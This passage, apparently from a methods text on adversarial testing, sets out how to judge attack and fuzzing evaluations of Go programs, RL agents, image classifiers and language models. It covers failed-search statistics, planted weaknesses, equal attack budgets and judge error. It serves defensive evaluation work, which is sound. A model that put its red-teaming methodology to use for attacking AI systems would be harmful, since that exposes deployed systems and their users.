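An attack may work only under some conditions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained attackers against versions of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move. One attacker beat a specially defended version in 81% of games when that version searched 512 steps per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. The attack proves that the version has a weakness at 512 steps. A different attacker beat the same version in 42% of games at 65,536 steps, so the first attacker's low win rate at 4,096 steps does not show that a longer search removes the weakness.

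A failure must also be avoidable to show a weakness in the agent. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of finding situations in which a trained agent crashes. It counted a crash only if a second, separately trained agent completed the task from the same starting point. This rule excludes impossible tasks, but it also excludes any weakness that the two agents share.

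One successful run is weak evidence of how easy the weakness is to find. If one run in five finds it, the 95% confidence interval for the chance that a run succeeds is about 0.5% to 72%. A report should include the failed runs too, because readers can't make even this rough estimate from the successful run alone.

### What a failed search leaves open

Suppose each independent run has a probability p of finding a certain weakness. The probability that n runs all miss it is

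(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run has a 20% chance of finding the weakness, five runs will all miss it 33% of the time, and a tester needs 14 runs to bring that risk below 5%. If the chance is 5% per run, the tester needs 59. Five failed runs are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any chance per run up to 45%.

This calculation assumes that p is the same in every run and greater than zero. But p depends on the search as well as the victim, and the reward can make it practically zero. For example, an attacker that earns 10 points for a collision and nothing for making a car stop in a dangerous place may cause such a stop early in training, but it has no incentive to do so again. A new seed changes the attacker's early experience but not its reward, so further runs will mostly find more collisions.

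Using several rewards can help when the tester does not know which one suits the weakness. Suppose a reward has a 50% chance of giving each run a 20% chance of success, and a 50% chance of giving it none. Fourteen runs with that reward then have a 52% chance of missing the weakness, and more runs cannot bring this below 50%. If the tester splits the 14 runs evenly between two such rewards, and whether one is suitable is independent of the other, the chance of missing it falls to 37%. Choosing the rewards in advance also prevents a tester who hopes for a clean result from dropping the ones most likely to expose a weakness.

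An attacker's training can also get stuck, which makes the victim look safer than it is. Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a KataGo attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did fairly well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the final attacker beat every defender, even when the defenders searched for longer. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers' training had got stuck and that those three defenders were no more robust than the others.

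Böhme argues that statistics can still put a number on the remaining risk, using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If f₁ is the number of behaviours that appeared exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test shows a new behaviour is about

f₁ / n.

For example, if three behaviours each appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the chance that the next test shows a new behaviour is about 0.03%. If no test has caused an error, this estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next test will. *STADS* (2018) sets out the method in full and gives an example in which the observed chance of a new behaviour was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. At 1,000 tests per second, a new behaviour would still appear about every 14 hours.

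*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more sceptical. It concludes that a program surviving 300 hours of automated testing gives little or no evidence about what remains undiscovered. Ecologists can estimate a lake's fish population by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both, but this method requires independent samples, and program outputs are not independent. It is also often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause.

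The two positions partly concern different quantities. Böhme's formula estimates what the same testing method will find next, which is useful for deciding when to stop testing. It does not estimate how many weaknesses remain or predict what a different method would find. It also fits a learning attacker poorly, because the attacker's tests change as it trains. And a weakness that random testing almost never reaches can be easy to exploit once someone knows about it. An earlier attacker beat an undefended KataGo in 97% of games by building a ring-shaped pattern that KataGo had not learned to handle in its practice games against itself.

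### Checking that the search works

A failed search is more convincing if the same method can find known weaknesses. Hou and colleagues checked this on Bitcoin before they studied other blockchains.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) tested a learned attacker on simple poker strategies whose worst-case loss they could calculate exactly. The table shows how much of that loss the learned attacker found and how much an older method found using a hand-written rule about poker.

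| Victim's strategy | Learned attacker | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 69% | 99.1% |
| Play at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of the possible loss against one victim, and that victim was different for each method. Taking the better result for each victim would have recovered at least 98.9% of the possible loss. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) follows this approach by training three attackers with different algorithms and reporting the strongest result, which it still calls a lower bound.

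When a system has no known weakness, researchers can plant one. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, did this for image classifiers, where an attack is a tiny change to an image that alters the classifier's answer. They replaced the last layer of each defended network so that such a change was certain to exist for every image tested. They then ran the attack from the original evaluation and required it to succeed at least 95% of the time.

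The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. One of these attacks found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected an error in the code and let the attack take more steps, it found the weakness every time. The defence's accuracy under attack, originally reported as 60%, fell to at most 1%.

The 13 defences were not a random sample, since stronger attacks broke all of them, so 11 in 13 is not an estimate for the whole field. But Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had already warned in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing such defences are soon shown to be wrong. An evaluation can also pass the test and still be flawed, as two did. In one of them, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

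Random testing is a useful baseline for reinforcement-learning victims too. MDPFuzz, introduced in 2022, changes starting situations to make an agent fail, and was designed to favour tests that lead to unfamiliar behaviour. Its original evaluation did not include random testing. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) reports serious bugs in MDPFuzz's code. In one task, the program saved the end of each test instead of its starting point, so later tests began after the agent had already failed or finished. The replication team rewrote the method and added random testing as a baseline. In most cases, a simpler version that ignored unfamiliarity found more faults than the full method.

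In tests by Kang and colleagues, an updated version of MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three tasks, so it was useful even though its main idea did not seem to help. But its crashes in CARLA varied little. It found an average of 291, which fell into two groups of similar behaviour, while another method found 188 in about ten groups. The starting situations that led to crashes also hardly overlapped between methods, so each method missed many that the others found. The underlying weaknesses may have differed less than this suggests, since the same weakness can cause crashes from many starting points.

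### Comparing two defences fairly

Two defences with the same weakness can look different if one is tested with more runs. If each run has a 20% chance of finding the weakness, a defence tested with three runs survives 51% of the time, while one tested with 14 survives 4.4% of the time.

The number of attempts within a test matters in the same way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attacks on a language model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. The comparison therefore does not show which attack was better.

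Equal effort is not always easy to define. Kang and colleagues gave each testing method 12 hours. The table shows four of the methods on a task where a simulated two-legged robot walks over rough ground. QDFuzz searches for varied failures, and SeqDivFuzz stops a test early if it resembles previous ones.

| Method | Tests run | Crashes found | Crashes per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 |
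| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in the time available, but QDFuzz found the most per test. Comparisons of defences can also depend on whether the attacker's effort is measured in time or in tests. If a defence makes the victim slower, an attacker with a fixed amount of computing time gets less practice against it. This helps if attackers have limited computing power, but it does not mean the victim makes fewer mistakes. A fair report would give both the computing time and the number of games or tests.

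A judge's errors can also distort the comparison. If α is the true success rate, the judge will report on average

(share of real successes it recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly accepts) × (1 − α).

Suppose attacks on two systems both succeed half the time. If the judge correctly labels 90% of successes on the first system but counts 30% of failures as successes, the measured success rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second system, the measured rate is 46%. The second system then looks safer, although the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack.

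### Why each defence needs a new attacker

Even with a perfect judge and equal effort, an attack test is not enough to assess a system if the attacker was trained against a different one. Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses for Go programs against the ring-shaped attack and its variants.

| Defence | Games lost to known attackers | Games lost to a retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from known attacks | 0% | 92% |
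| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 90% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The amount of search varied, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. Retraining the attacker took 8% of the computing used for the first defence and 26% of that used for the second. Gleave and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they retrained attackers against their defended robots.

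The defences did help, because attacks generally took more computing, especially when the victim searched for longer. The computing used in a successful attack is therefore a useful second measure, but it gives only an upper limit on the minimum needed, because someone may later find an attack that uses less.

Retraining a victim on the failures one method finds can make it do worse against other methods. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on the crashes found by each method, then repeated all the searches. After training on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 42% fewer crashes, but random testing found 15% more and MDPFuzz 31% more. A developer who reran only QDFuzz would have missed these increases. Training on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number found by every method, by between 2% and 80%, although SeqDivFuzz had found by far the fewest crashes itself.

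### Deciding which failures matter

A tester who keeps changing the reward until the system fails may find a failure that doesn't matter. Corso and colleagues' original attacker, for example, mostly found collisions that the car could not have avoided. Such an attack is real, but it is poor evidence that the system is unsafe.

The best answer to this objection is to state before the search which failures count and how to recognise them. The tester can then adjust the reward to help training, as long as the definition of failure stays fixed. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of a loose definition. They examined ten requests that a published test used as examples of political activity banned by OpenAI's rules. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case and clearly not in two, and that the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on these requests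 is therefore weak evidence about safety.

A strict definition of failure can exclude surprising failures that turn out to matter. Böhme notes that an automatic check for crashes will miss an attack that gives a user extra privileges without causing a crash, even if a test triggers the attack. Testers can still explore freely and report anything unexpected as a discovery. To measure how often such a failure occurs, they can add it to the definition and run a new search.
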